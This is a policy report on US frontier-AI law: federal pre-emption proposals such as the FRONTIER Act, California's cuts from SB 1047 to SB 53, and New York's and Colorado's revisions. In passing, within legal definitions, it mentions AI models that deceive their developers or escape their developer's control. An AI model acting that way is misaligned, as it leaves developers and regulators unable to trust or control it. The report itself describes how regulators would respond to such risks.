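A federal law could end the argument over matching state rules by replacing those rules. Supporters of pre-emption want Congress to take over the regulation of frontier AI, which would also take it away from the attorneys general and agencies that enforce the state laws. Since 2025, supporters have pursued pre-emption through a budget bill, an executive order and several draft statutes. By December 2026, Congress had passed none of the bills.

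### The case for a federal enforcer

A developer trains a frontier model once and sells it in every state, so the strictest state's rules can govern what the whole country gets. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, backed a federal bill in July 2026 as an alternative to a "fifty-state patchwork", according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). OpenAI says in *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that a national framework would serve the country best. So far, though, the three frontier laws are very similar, and a real patchwork would require a bill like California's AB 1 to pass.

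The argument from expertise is stronger. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI argues that the federal government has far more regulatory capacity than any state. His first example is Illinois, where the law tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards" but gives no agency explicit power to write them, and the developer pays the auditor. He expects auditors to compete over who causes their customers the least trouble. In California, he says, xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a bare framework that describes its practices in general terms, and the state has no realistic way to demand more. A federal agency with the power to set minimum requirements could demand more detail.

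National security is another argument for national enforcement. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from everyone. A state attorney general has neither that power nor the intelligence agencies' knowledge of how foreign hackers might use a model. Bullock concludes that Congress should legislate, because officials had improvised with powers meant for other purposes and given the company no due process.

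### The reply from states and safety groups

Critics of pre-emption mostly accept that federal expertise would help, but they object that the proposals would certainly remove state enforcers and might not produce a working federal one. Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* (2026) complained that a draft left oversight largely to a federal government that had repeatedly failed to pass meaningful AI protections. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, as saying, "A national AI standard should protect at least as much as it preempts."

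State attorneys general of both parties opposed a federal freeze on state AI laws in 2025. The law firm Kelley Drye's *Bipartisan Coalition of State AGs Oppose Federal Effort to Block State AI* (2025) raised the possibility of a "regulatory vacuum". Attorneys general can oppose a freeze and still want federal rules. In September 2026 Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, called on Congress to act, according to the title of her office's *Attorney General Mayes Urges Congress to Protect Americans from Unchecked AI Development*.

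Pre-emption would not quite remove all enforcement. The House proposals leave generally applicable laws alone, and Kelley Drye expected attorneys general to keep using their laws against unfair and deceptive business practices. An attorney general could probably sue a company that lied in its published safety policy. But those laws don't require a company to publish a policy, report an incident or hire an auditor, so a cautious company could lower its risk of being sued by publishing less.

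As long as three states can each sue, one reluctant official can't stop enforcement everywhere. Bullock points out that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary whose department would run the federal system, has generally signaled skepticism about AI safety concerns.

### The proposals in order

| Proposal | State enforcement it would remove | Federal enforcement it would add | Status in December 2026 |
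|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Most AI-specific state laws, for ten years | None | The Senate struck it 99–1 in July 2025 |
| Executive order, December 2025 | None directly; it relies on lawsuits and funding | No new duties for developers | Signed, with no statute behind its pre-emption aims |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft | Laws on developing AI models, for three years | Outside audits; fines of up to $1 million per violation per day | The sponsors reworked its frontier rules into the FRONTIER Act |
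| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Frontier laws on transparency, audits and incident reports | Similar fines and audits, plus emergency orders to suspend a model | Not passed; sponsor announced an update in November |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | State AI laws, with the scope unpublished | A duty of care and a power to block releases | Not passed |
| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | State laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports | A power to ask a court to block a model | Not passed; Anthropic promised a rewrite |

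The first attempt was a moratorium on state enforcement that offered states nothing in return. Section 43201(c) of the 2025 budget bill would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing laws that "limit," "restrict," or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. That wording would have covered hiring laws like those of Colorado and New York City as well as any law on frontier AI. Negotiators cut the ten years to five before the Senate removed the provision, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026) calls the vote a clear rejection.

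Ordinary pre-emption replaces a state statute with a federal one, while a moratorium pauses state authority without requiring any federal standard (Center for American Progress, 2025). The think tank also expected a revived moratorium to fall outside the special budget procedure and therefore to need 60 votes in the Senate. That would require some Democratic votes, which may be why later drafts added federal enforcement.

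In December 2025, President Trump tried another route, an executive order. An executive order can't void a state law by itself, so this one directs agencies to put pressure on the states. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and it put some federal broadband money at risk for states whose laws the administration considers too burdensome. Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026) describes the other instructions. The Commerce Department must publish an evaluation of "onerous" state laws, and the Federal Trade Commission must issue a policy statement on state laws that require changes to a model's truthful output. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must consider whether to adopt a federal disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws. Only the FCC proceeding might give developers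 a new federal duty, and the order doesn't require it to produce a rule.

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, spent months looking for a Democratic partner and found one in Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. Their Great American AI Act, published as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026, would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. In exchange, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to hire licensed outside evaluators to audit them every six months. State attorneys general could still have sued, but under the federal rules.

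Parts of the draft were stronger than state law. Each day of a violation would have counted separately, so a company that ignored a duty for a month could have faced $30 million in penalties. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million, unless a court treats each day as a new violation. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the draft's definition of a critical safety incident did not require harm, so it could have covered stolen model weights before anyone was hurt. But the definition left out models that deceive their developers, which California's definition includes.

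Bullock called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but judged that it would do more harm than good, mainly because it would override too many state laws. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only federal law could do. He expects judges applying the draft to look at what a state law does in practice, as the Court did in that case. That would probably void Colorado's new law and Texas's AI law, and perhaps some child-safety rules for chatbots. It would also block any new state AI laws through 2029.

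He also found a gap in the federal half. Regulators could fine a developer for failing to hire an evaluator, but it was unclear from the draft what would happen if the evaluator found the company's safety measures inadequate.

The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act spent seven weeks taking comments and narrowed its pre-emption of state law, according to a release from Trahan's office on Capitol Releases. They introduced the bill on 23 July. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the bill would pre-empt only state rules for developers on transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. The summary names the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as the targets. States would keep their laws on how companies use AI, on protecting minors and on their own purchases.

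Unlike SB 53, the bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A company that defied such an order could face fines of up to $10 million per violation per day. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding.

Under the evaluation rules in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), state attorneys general could opt in as enforcers, but the federal government would have priority. A state could not sue over a violation while the US attorney general was suing the same company over it. A state case already under way would pause, and would resume only if the federal case ended without a binding decision on the merits. A lenient federal judgment could therefore end a stronger state case. State attorneys general would receive redacted evaluation reports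 and could ask a federal official to review the redactions, while the US attorney general could read the full reports.

The bill dropped the June draft's whistleblower protections. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* and an online essay, *Congress moves at tech pace*, both objected. The essay points out that employees could report a danger through the bill's channel but would have no protection against being fired for it. California's protections might survive, since whistleblowing isn't among the subjects the bill takes from the states.

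Timing is a more serious problem. One supporter quoted on Capitol Releases asked that state laws stay in force until their federal replacements are ready. The largest developers would not have to hire a licensed evaluator until a year after the government licensed the first one with room for clients, so the duty would never start if officials licensed nobody. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027 and officials issued that first license as soon as the rules were due, in July, the companies could wait until July 2028, six months after Illinois's audits would have begun.

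The bill went to two House committees on the day its sponsors introduced it, as LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows.

In September, Republican senators John Thune, the majority leader, and Ted Cruz were negotiating a separate bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes the terms, which Reuters reported from aides and others close to the talks. Developers would have a duty of care to design products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would override state AI laws.

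As proposed, this goes further than any state frontier law, and it resembles the release ban that New York deleted. But as of September, the senators had not published a text or decided who would run the tests and how much power the government would have. Senator Marsha Blackburn's rival bill also combines pre-emption with a duty of care, which the FTC would enforce, according to the National Law Review.

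On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other agency could suspend a model. The bill would also override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

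Nathan Calvin of Encode said Anthropic's draft made him "viscerally angry". Shakeel Hashim, writing for Transformer, found it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, mainly because evaluators could certify themselves and the government would find it much harder to block a dangerous model. Blocking would be harder largely because the model would stay in use until a judge ruled. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary issues the order first and justifies it at a hearing afterwards.

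There is a case for involving a judge, because Anthropic lost a product in June to an order issued without due process. The FRONTIER Act addresses the same worry by making its emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic told lawmakers that its pre-emption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Better wording would not answer either of Hashim's points.

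Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The most important question for the states is whether the new version sets a floor, which would let them keep or pass stronger rules, or a ceiling, which would not. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, had attacked the June draft for creating a ceiling.

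### How proposals that have not passed already matter

The Justice Department can go to court without a new statute, and it has moved to join xAI's lawsuit against Colorado. The threat to broadband money could work without a lawsuit, because a state might decide that a modest AI law isn't worth the risk. The White House has also lobbied legislators directly, as it did with Doug Fiefia's transparency bill in Utah.

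The prospect of a federal law gives cautious politicians a reason to wait, as Zoe Lofgren's reaction to the SB 1047 veto showed. It could also make state budget officials hesitate to pay for specialists to enforce a law that Congress could soon override, though no public record shows that this has happened.

Some states have enacted their own laws anyway. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week after the executive order, and Illinois enacted its audit law in July 2026, after the June draft had proposed to displace it. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC, a privacy group, has contested every one of the federal measures since December 2025. Pre-emption also divides Republicans. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that Representative Chip Roy of Texas called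 it a non-starter.

### What would settle the dispute

Bullock would accept "one-to-one" pre-emption, in which states lose only the kinds of rules that the federal law supplies. Steinhauser's test sets much the same condition. A reader can apply either standard to a bill's text by checking whether the federal enforcer gets at least the powers the states lose.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act does well on several of them. Its fines are higher than California's, its definition of an incident covers stolen weights even if no one is injured, and it requires the outside audits that California dropped. It does worse on independence and timing, because a federal case can put a state's case on hold and the evaluations depend on the Commerce Department issuing licenses. It would also take away powers that states have not used yet. For example, it would bar California from passing the parts of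 AB 1 that speed up incident reports and put state-assigned evaluators inside companies.

Enforcement powers also require staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a proposal for mandatory federal testing before release, with a deadline after which a developer could release the model even if testing was unfinished. It concluded that the requirement would bind developers only as far as the testing agency could keep up.

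Three clauses would answer most of the states' objections: one keeping state laws in force until the federal system is running, one letting a state's case continue alongside a federal one, and one allowing stronger state rules. If the final text leaves them out, supporters of pre-emption would have to explain why states need to stop enforcing their own laws before federal enforcement begins.

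## What California cut between SB 1047 and SB 53

SB 53, the California law that the FRONTIER Act would partly displace, began as a replacement for SB 1047, a much stricter bill also written by Senator Scott Wiener. Wiener and legislative staff described the last round of cuts to SB 53 differently. At a hearing on 11 September 2025, Wiener called the bill's safety disclosures "streamlined and simplified", according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote for the same hearing that legislators had narrowed the bill "in several significant ways". The bill's successive versions support the staff on most points, but the best-known cut, to the maximum fine, is harder to judge.

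### SB 1047 before the veto

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as both chambers passed it, mainly covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. It required developers, before training, to secure the model against theft, build the ability to shut it down and write a safety protocol specific enough for an outsider to tell whether they had followed it. It barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing mass casualties or comparable harm. It also gave them 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general. The theft of a model's weights counted as an incident if it demonstrably raised the risk of such harm, even if nobody was hurt.

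An earlier version of SB 1047 would also have created a specialist regulator, the Frontier Model Division. According to a June staff analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), the division would have accredited auditors, reviewed developers' yearly certifications of compliance, and advised the attorney general on possible violations. A five-member Board of Frontier Models would have supervised it, and fees would have covered its costs. Those fees were meant to prevent the funding problem that SB 53 later faced, when the state's Department of Justice said it could not absorb the cost of handling the bill.

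Wiener amended SB 1047 in mid-August, two weeks before the final votes. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* explained the changes for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. Three of the changes directly affected enforcement.

The first change was to the fines. Under the June version of the bill, the attorney general could have sought up to 10 percent of the cost of developing a model, excluding labor, for a first violation and 30 percent for a later one. The August version allowed these fines only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety, and it based the percentages on computing costs alone. A developer that never published its protocol would have owed no fine under this rule if no such harm or threat resulted. The attorney general could still have asked a court to order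 the company to comply, although Calvin noted that California courts set a high bar for such orders.

Wiener also dropped the penalty of perjury for false certifications. A senior executive would instead sign a "statement of compliance", subject to the ordinary law on filing false documents with a public agency.

The amendments removed the planned Frontier Model Division. They gave the existing Government Operations Agency the division's power to update the computing threshold, issue safety guidance and write rules for auditors, and expanded the board to nine members. They also eliminated the fees, and the final text assigned no agency to review compliance filings for the attorney general.

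Some of the August changes strengthened the bill. Developers would have had to publish redacted protocols and audit reports instead of sending them only to the regulator, and auditors who knowingly misrepresented their findings could have faced fines. But the bill that Newsom vetoed in September had already lost its regulator and most of its power to punish a company before harm occurred. Comparisons between SB 53 and SB 1047 often depend on which version of SB 1047 the speaker means.

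### SB 53 from January to September 2025

SB 53, as Wiener introduced it in January 2025, had two fairly uncontroversial parts: whistleblower protections and a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups. The Senate passed it 37–0 on 28 May, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses. Wiener added rules on safety frameworks and incident reports in July, after that vote, as MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes.

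The 8 July text applied to any company that trained a model above the computing threshold, whatever its revenue. Companies had to report incidents to the attorney general and publish their assessments of the risks from models they used internally. The amount of the fine was still blank.

The bill was at its strongest after the hearing on 16 July, when Wiener agreed to amendments proposed by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They added yearly outside audits from 2030 and tiered fines. They also required companies to report when a model first crossed one of their own danger thresholds, and lowered the number of deaths or serious injuries that made a risk "catastrophic" from 100 to 50. But they exempted companies with $100 million or less in revenue and gave developers 30 days to fix a first minor violation.

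The cuts came in at least two batches after the bill left the appropriations committee on 29 August. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), a floor analysis of the 2 September text, gives a revenue threshold of $500 million and no longer mentions audits. Under that text, the attorney general still received incident reports and could redefine which developers the law covered. The 5 September text removed both roles.

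Adam Billen of Encode told the September hearing that the final amendments were negotiated with stakeholders and the governor's administration. Newsom's veto of SB 1047 gave his office some leverage in those talks, much as Hochul's office had in New York.

California's procedure produced a better public record than New York's. An Assembly rule sent the heavily amended bill back to the privacy committee, whose staff had to explain what had changed. The committee approved the new text 12–1. The Assembly passed it 59–7 on 12 September and the Senate agreed 29–8 the next day, as LegiScan's *CA SB53* shows. All thirteen changes on the staff's list therefore came before the final vote.

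### The committee's thirteen changes

The table sorts the staff's list by the four parts of an enforcement provision and compares the final law with the July version. The dates show when each change first appears in the surviving analyses, so some changes dated 5 September could be a few days older.

| Part | Change | Date | Effect on enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may act | Attorney general can no longer adjust which developers the law covers | 5 September | Reduced |
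| Who may act | State law overrides local rules on catastrophic risk | 5 September | Arguable |
| Trigger | Revenue threshold rises from $100 million to $500 million | 2 September | Reduced |
| Trigger | Models below the computing threshold drop out | 5 September | Reduced |
| Trigger | Narrower definitions of dangerous conduct | 5 September | Reduced |
| Trigger | Exemptions for public information, lost share value and lawful federal activity | 5 September | Clarified |
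| Trigger | Some incidents count only if they cause harm | 5 September | Reduced |
| Trigger | False statements allowed if reasonable and in good faith | 5 September | Arguable |
| Cost | Maximum fine falls from $10 million to $1 million | 5 September | Arguable |
| Who checks | Outside audits dropped | 2 September | Reduced |
| Who checks | Contractors lose whistleblower protection | 5 September | Reduced |
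| Who checks | Internal-use risk assessments become confidential | 5 September | Reduced |
| Who checks | Simpler disclosures, with a short report for smaller developers | 5 September | Arguable |

Eight of the thirteen changes clearly reduced enforcement. Only the exemptions look like purely cleanup. One, for example, excludes a fall in a company's stock price from the $1 billion in damage that makes a risk catastrophic.

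The higher revenue threshold had a mixed effect on coverage. Companies with revenue between $100 million and $500 million avoided the heaviest duties and the fines. Companies below $100 million, which the July text had left out entirely, now have to publish basic facts about their models and report incidents, though they face no fine if they don't. The final law also counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates, which makes it harder for a rich parent company to keep a small AI subsidiary below the threshold.

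The attorney general lost the power to adjust the law's scope, but that power was already limited. The July text let the office update the definition of a large developer, but covering companies with fewer resources or companies well behind the frontier would have required a new statute. The Department of Technology must now send legislators its recommendations each year, starting by 1 January 2027. Legislators can ignore them, whereas the attorney general's regulations would have been binding.

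The rule on local laws covers city and county measures adopted since the start of 2025 to regulate how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, is the most obvious place that might have passed one. How much this weakened enforcement depends on whether a city or county would have acted.

The good-faith exception protects a false statement from the ban only if the company made it in good faith and the statement was reasonable. A company that sincerely but carelessly misdescribed its safety testing could still face a fine.

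### The smaller maximum fine

The committee correctly lists a cut in the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, but the $10 million maximum in the July text applied to only one kind of violation.

| Violation by a large developer | July ceiling | Final ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Unknowing, with no serious danger | $10,000, after 30 days to fix a first violation | $1 million |
| Knowing without serious danger, or unknowing with it | $100,000 | $1 million |
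| Knowing, with serious danger, first time | $1 million | $1 million |
| Knowing, with serious danger, repeated | $10 million | $1 million |

"Serious danger" here means a material risk of death, serious physical injury or catastrophe. The maximum penalty fell only for companies that knowingly created such a danger more than once. It rose for most other violations, and the 30-day cure period disappeared.

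In a letter that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection printed, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations objected to a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error." They also asked for at least 60 days to fix violations, but did not get them. The industry's public complaints therefore do not explain the new scale of fines well, although the companies with most to fear from the $10 million fine may have preferred the change.

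The final law ties each fine to the severity of the violation, so a court would probably set a small fine for a late report. The July text specified the ceilings, while the final law leaves more to the court. Large fines are most needed to deter repeat offenders who knowingly endanger people, so the cut matters more than the number of affected cases suggests.

Staff called SB 53's approach "a much more lenient enforcement mechanism and penalty" than SB 1047's. They were right about the size of the fine, since SB 1047's maximum for a first violation would have been more than $10 million for a newly trained model, but too harsh about what triggers one. After the August 2024 amendments, SB 1047 would have allowed fines only when a violation caused harm or an imminent threat, while SB 53 allows them when a large developer fails to publish its framework.

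Besides fines, SB 1047 would have let the attorney general seek court orders, damages and punitive damages. SB 53 lists only fines, though it leaves remedies under other laws in place.

### Definitions and disclosures

Some of the largest cuts are to the definitions, and the staff's list describes them only as "narrowing and refining". In July, the dangerous capabilities that could make a risk catastrophic included the ability to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) counts a cyberattack only if the model carries it out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If criminals directed a model step by step through an attack that cost banks $2 billion, the developer would probably have nothing to report under SB 53, and its framework would not have to address that risk.

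SB 53's two definitions of a critical safety incident appear hastily drafted. The reporting rules count the theft of model weights only if someone is hurt, while the whistleblower chapter also counts thefts that lead to property damage. The practical effect is small, because the whistleblower definition mostly helps decide which employees are protected, but careful editing would have caught the inconsistency.

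The disclosure rules affect enforcement because the attorney general can fine a company for breaking its own framework only if the framework commits it to something. SB 1047 required objective and detailed commitments. The July text of SB 53 would have required a protocol written "in specific detail". The final law requires a large developer to describe how it "approaches" ten topics, such as cybersecurity and the use of outside assessors. A company can satisfy that with general language, which helps explain the bare framework from xAI that Charlie Bullock criticized.

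Companies also have to disclose less about testing. Under the July text, a company that hired an outside evaluator would have had to disclose whether the evaluator was independent, how much access it had before release, and whether the company had limited what the evaluator could tell the public or officials. The final law requires only a summary of the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It also omits the July text's requirement to say whether the company could promptly shut down its own copies of a model.

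Internal-use assessments cover models that a company runs in-house, including unreleased ones. The committee's staff thought them particularly important because the most serious risks may emerge well before release. The July text would have required companies to publish these assessments on their websites. Now a company sends a summary to the Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, and the summaries are exempt from the public records law.

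There is a reasonable case for secrecy, since an assessment might describe a weakness that hackers could use. The business groups argued that even the confidential summaries could attract hackers. But the statute's clause on sharing reports with other agencies mentions incident reports and employees' reports, not these summaries, so the attorney general, the only official who can sue, may never see them.

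### Changes missing from the list

The staff's list leaves out several changes that affect enforcement, and they point in both directions.

One cut removed the duty to report when a model first crosses a company's own danger threshold. Crossing a threshold was the only reportable event in the July text that did not require harm, theft or misbehavior by a model. The report would have warned the state about what a model could do before it did anything.

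SB 53 also moved incident reports from the attorney general to the Office of Emergency Services, which did not save the state much. The California Legislature's floor analysis of the 5 September text, *SB 53* (2025), estimates that the emergency office's new work may cost in the low millions of dollars a year, roughly what the Department of Justice had expected to spend. The emergency office may pass the reports to the attorney general, who can act on them, but the statute doesn't require it to.

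Removing the cure period, however, strengthened enforcement, and so did adding the words "comply with." The July text required large developers to "write, implement" and publish their safety protocols. By 2 September the bill also required them to "comply with" those protocols, and the final law specifically lists failure to do so as a violation that can lead to a fine. A judge might have read "implement" as already requiring compliance, but companies can no longer argue otherwise.

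### What stayed in the law

The duty to publish and follow a safety framework survived every round of cuts, as did the attorney general's power to seek a fine for breaking it. Large developers must review their frameworks at least once a year. Developers must still report incidents within 15 days, and must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours about any that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The ban on materially false statements and the protections for safety employees remain in narrower form.

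The surviving reporting duty can still change without another vote in the legislature. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer can then tell the office that it will follow the federal standard instead. Breaking that standard would violate California law too, and the office must withdraw the designation if the federal standard falls short. But the federal standard does not have to require reports to California, so the state could still fine a company for a missed report but no longer receive the reports.

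## What New York and Colorado changed after the vote

California's legislators narrowed SB 53 before their final vote, so companies there must follow the text that legislators passed. New York and Colorado made their changes after the vote. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 and rewrote it nine months later. Colorado enacted SB 24-205 in May 2024 and repealed it two years later, before it had applied to any company.

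People disagree about whether a law rewritten this way is still the law that legislators voted for. Defenders can point out that legislators also voted on the replacements, and that Colorado's senators approved theirs 34–1. Critics can reply that others had already narrowed the choice, since Governor Kathy Hochul had made the New York changes a condition of her signature and Colorado was facing a federal lawsuit when its legislators voted. Both accounts are accurate, but comparing the texts is a better way to judge, because a replacement could do the same job as the original in different words or do less.

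### The RAISE Act from June 2025 to March 2026

Hochul first offered to replace the whole act with California's text, then settled on a compromise with the sponsors and signed the act on 19 December 2025.

The governor signed the legislature's version of the bill while the compromise existed only as an agreement, so companies had to plan for rules that were not yet in any statute. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* therefore relied on the governor's press release to describe what the law would require. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) listed duties from the signed text alongside the new oversight office from the compromise.

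In March, legislators could legally have refused to pass the amendments and kept the stronger text, since the governor had already signed it. They kept the bargain because breaking it would have left the governor with little reason to sign the next contested bill on a similar promise.

The table compares the passed act with California's text and the chapter amendment Hochul signed on 27 March 2026. New York made all of its changes after passage.

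| Provision | Passed, June 2025 | California's text | Final, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine, first violation | $10 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Maximum fine, later violations | $30 million | $1 million | $3 million |
| Who has the heaviest duties | Developers that spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | Developers with over $500 million in revenue | Developers with over $500 million in revenue |
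| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline when lives are at imminent risk | No separate deadline | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees, contractors and officers | Safety employees | None in the act |
| State overseer | Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
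| Registration and fees | No | No | Yes |

The compromise set fines close to Hochul's opening position. The passed act's fine for a repeat violation was $29 million higher than California's, and the sponsors recovered $2 million of that difference.

New York's amended act is weaker on whistleblowers than both the original act and California's law. Cooley notes that the original act protected contractors, subcontractors and corporate officers as well as employees, and that the amendment removed those protections entirely. California kept a narrower version. An engineer in New York who warns the attorney general about a dangerous model must now look to general employment law for protection, which was not written with frontier AI in mind.

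The amendment also dropped the yearly outside audit that the signed text had required.

### Who the New York law covers

Replacing the computing-cost threshold with a revenue threshold changes which companies face the heaviest duties. Suppose a company has raised billions from investors and spent $300 million on computing but has little revenue. Under the June text, it would have been a large developer. Under the final act, it must report incidents and publish basic information when it releases a model, but it doesn't have to publish a safety framework, and the attorney general can't fine it.

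A state can check a company's revenue more easily than its computing costs, because companies already count revenue for tax purposes and can hide computing costs inside a cloud contract. But revenue measures how much a company sells, which has little to do with how dangerous its unreleased models are.

The June text also counted a model as "frontier" only if its training compute had cost more than $100 million. The final act removes that test and keeps only the threshold of 10^26 operations, which widens the law and will probably widen it further as computing gets cheaper. Cooley points out that the final act also counts the computing used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the later stages of training that adapt a model, so a model could cross the threshold after its initial training.

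Another change to the definition narrows the law. The June text covered models made by knowledge distillation, in which developers train a model to imitate a more powerful one. A distilled model can have many of the original's abilities but take a fraction of the computing to train. The final act covers a distilled model only if its own training passes the threshold.

The changes to the incident-reporting rules were also mixed. Alston & Bird had judged the original duty to report significantly stricter than California's because it set a 72-hour deadline and covered events short of an incident. Legislators kept the deadline but dropped much of that broader coverage. They also added a 24-hour deadline for emergencies. The amended act avoids a gap in California's law by requiring companies that follow an approved federal reporting standard to still send New York a copy of each report.

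The new definitions brought in some smaller companies and exempted some well-funded ones with little revenue so far. They can't make up for the loss of the release ban, because the act no longer requires any covered company to hold back a dangerous model.

### New York's new office

The strongest argument that the amendment improved the law is that it created an office within the Department of Financial Services, which Cooley describes as an active regulator with experience of receiving cyber-incident reports. The department calls it the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT.

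A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York until it has filed a disclosure statement with the office and paid a share of the office's costs. The statement names the company's legal entities, New York addresses, certain owners and contact people, and the company must renew it at least every two years. DIGIT must publish a list of the companies that file, so anyone will be able to see whether a well-known developer is missing.

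This resembles a license, but the disclosure statement covers who owns and runs the company, not whether its models are safe. The fine for failing to file is only $1,000 a day. A full year of fines would total $365,000, which is less than a tenth of one percent of revenue for any company large enough to owe it.

The fees could matter more than the registration, because they give the office money that doesn't depend on the legislature's yearly budget choices. In a November survey of state technology officials, 56 percent said they had no dedicated AI budget and 75 percent called insufficient staffing a major challenge, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). The survey was about how states manage their own use of AI, but the same budgets would have to pay for enforcement.

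DIGIT can also write rules, including ones that add to what companies must report or publish. It might use that power to restore some of what legislators cut, for example by requiring companies to report stolen model weights even if nobody has been hurt yet. California's emergency office has no comparable power.

This power helps both sides of the dispute over what legislators voted for. Defenders of the final law can say that it may eventually require more than the June 2025 text did. But legislators voted in June for a definite set of reporting duties, and a department whose head the governor appoints now decides whether to write equivalent ones. A governor who dislikes the law could leave the power unused.

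By December 2026 the office had mostly done administrative work. Its registration portal opened on 10 November, about seven weeks before the deadline for large developers to file. The attorney general's enforcement team, which lawyers there call the ASSET unit, was still hiring when she announced it a week later. Cristy Phillips, formerly special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, will lead it. StateScoop reports that the unit will also help enforce laws on chatbots that talk to suicidal users, on chatbot features that could harm children, and on intimate images. Those laws are likely to produce a steady flow of public complaints, and the few, highly technical RAISE Act cases could easily be neglected unless Phillips hires people specifically for them.

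The public will not see most of what the companies send. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, according to Bot Mutiny's *NY RAISE Act* (2026), a post on a site that covers AI failures. Outsiders will have to judge the office largely by the annual report it must start publishing in 2028.

Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that New York use an existing platform for financial regulators to share confidential reports with other states. California and Illinois will be collecting reports from the same few companies, so the three states' small offices could pool what they know. The Department of Financial Services would have an advantage over an emergency agency in doing this because it already belongs to that network of regulators.

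### How Colorado's first law ended

Colorado's 2024 act covered far more companies. It required the makers and users of "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, meaning automated decisions that disfavor people because of their race, sex or another protected trait. Soon after signing the act, Governor Jared Polis formed a working group to propose revisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*. Legislators postponed the act's start from February to June 2026. In April 2026 xAI sued, and the US Justice Department moved to join the case.

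The attorney general, Phil Weiser, and xAI jointly asked the court to pause enforcement of the act. The federal judge granted their motion on 27 April without deciding whether the act violated the Constitution.

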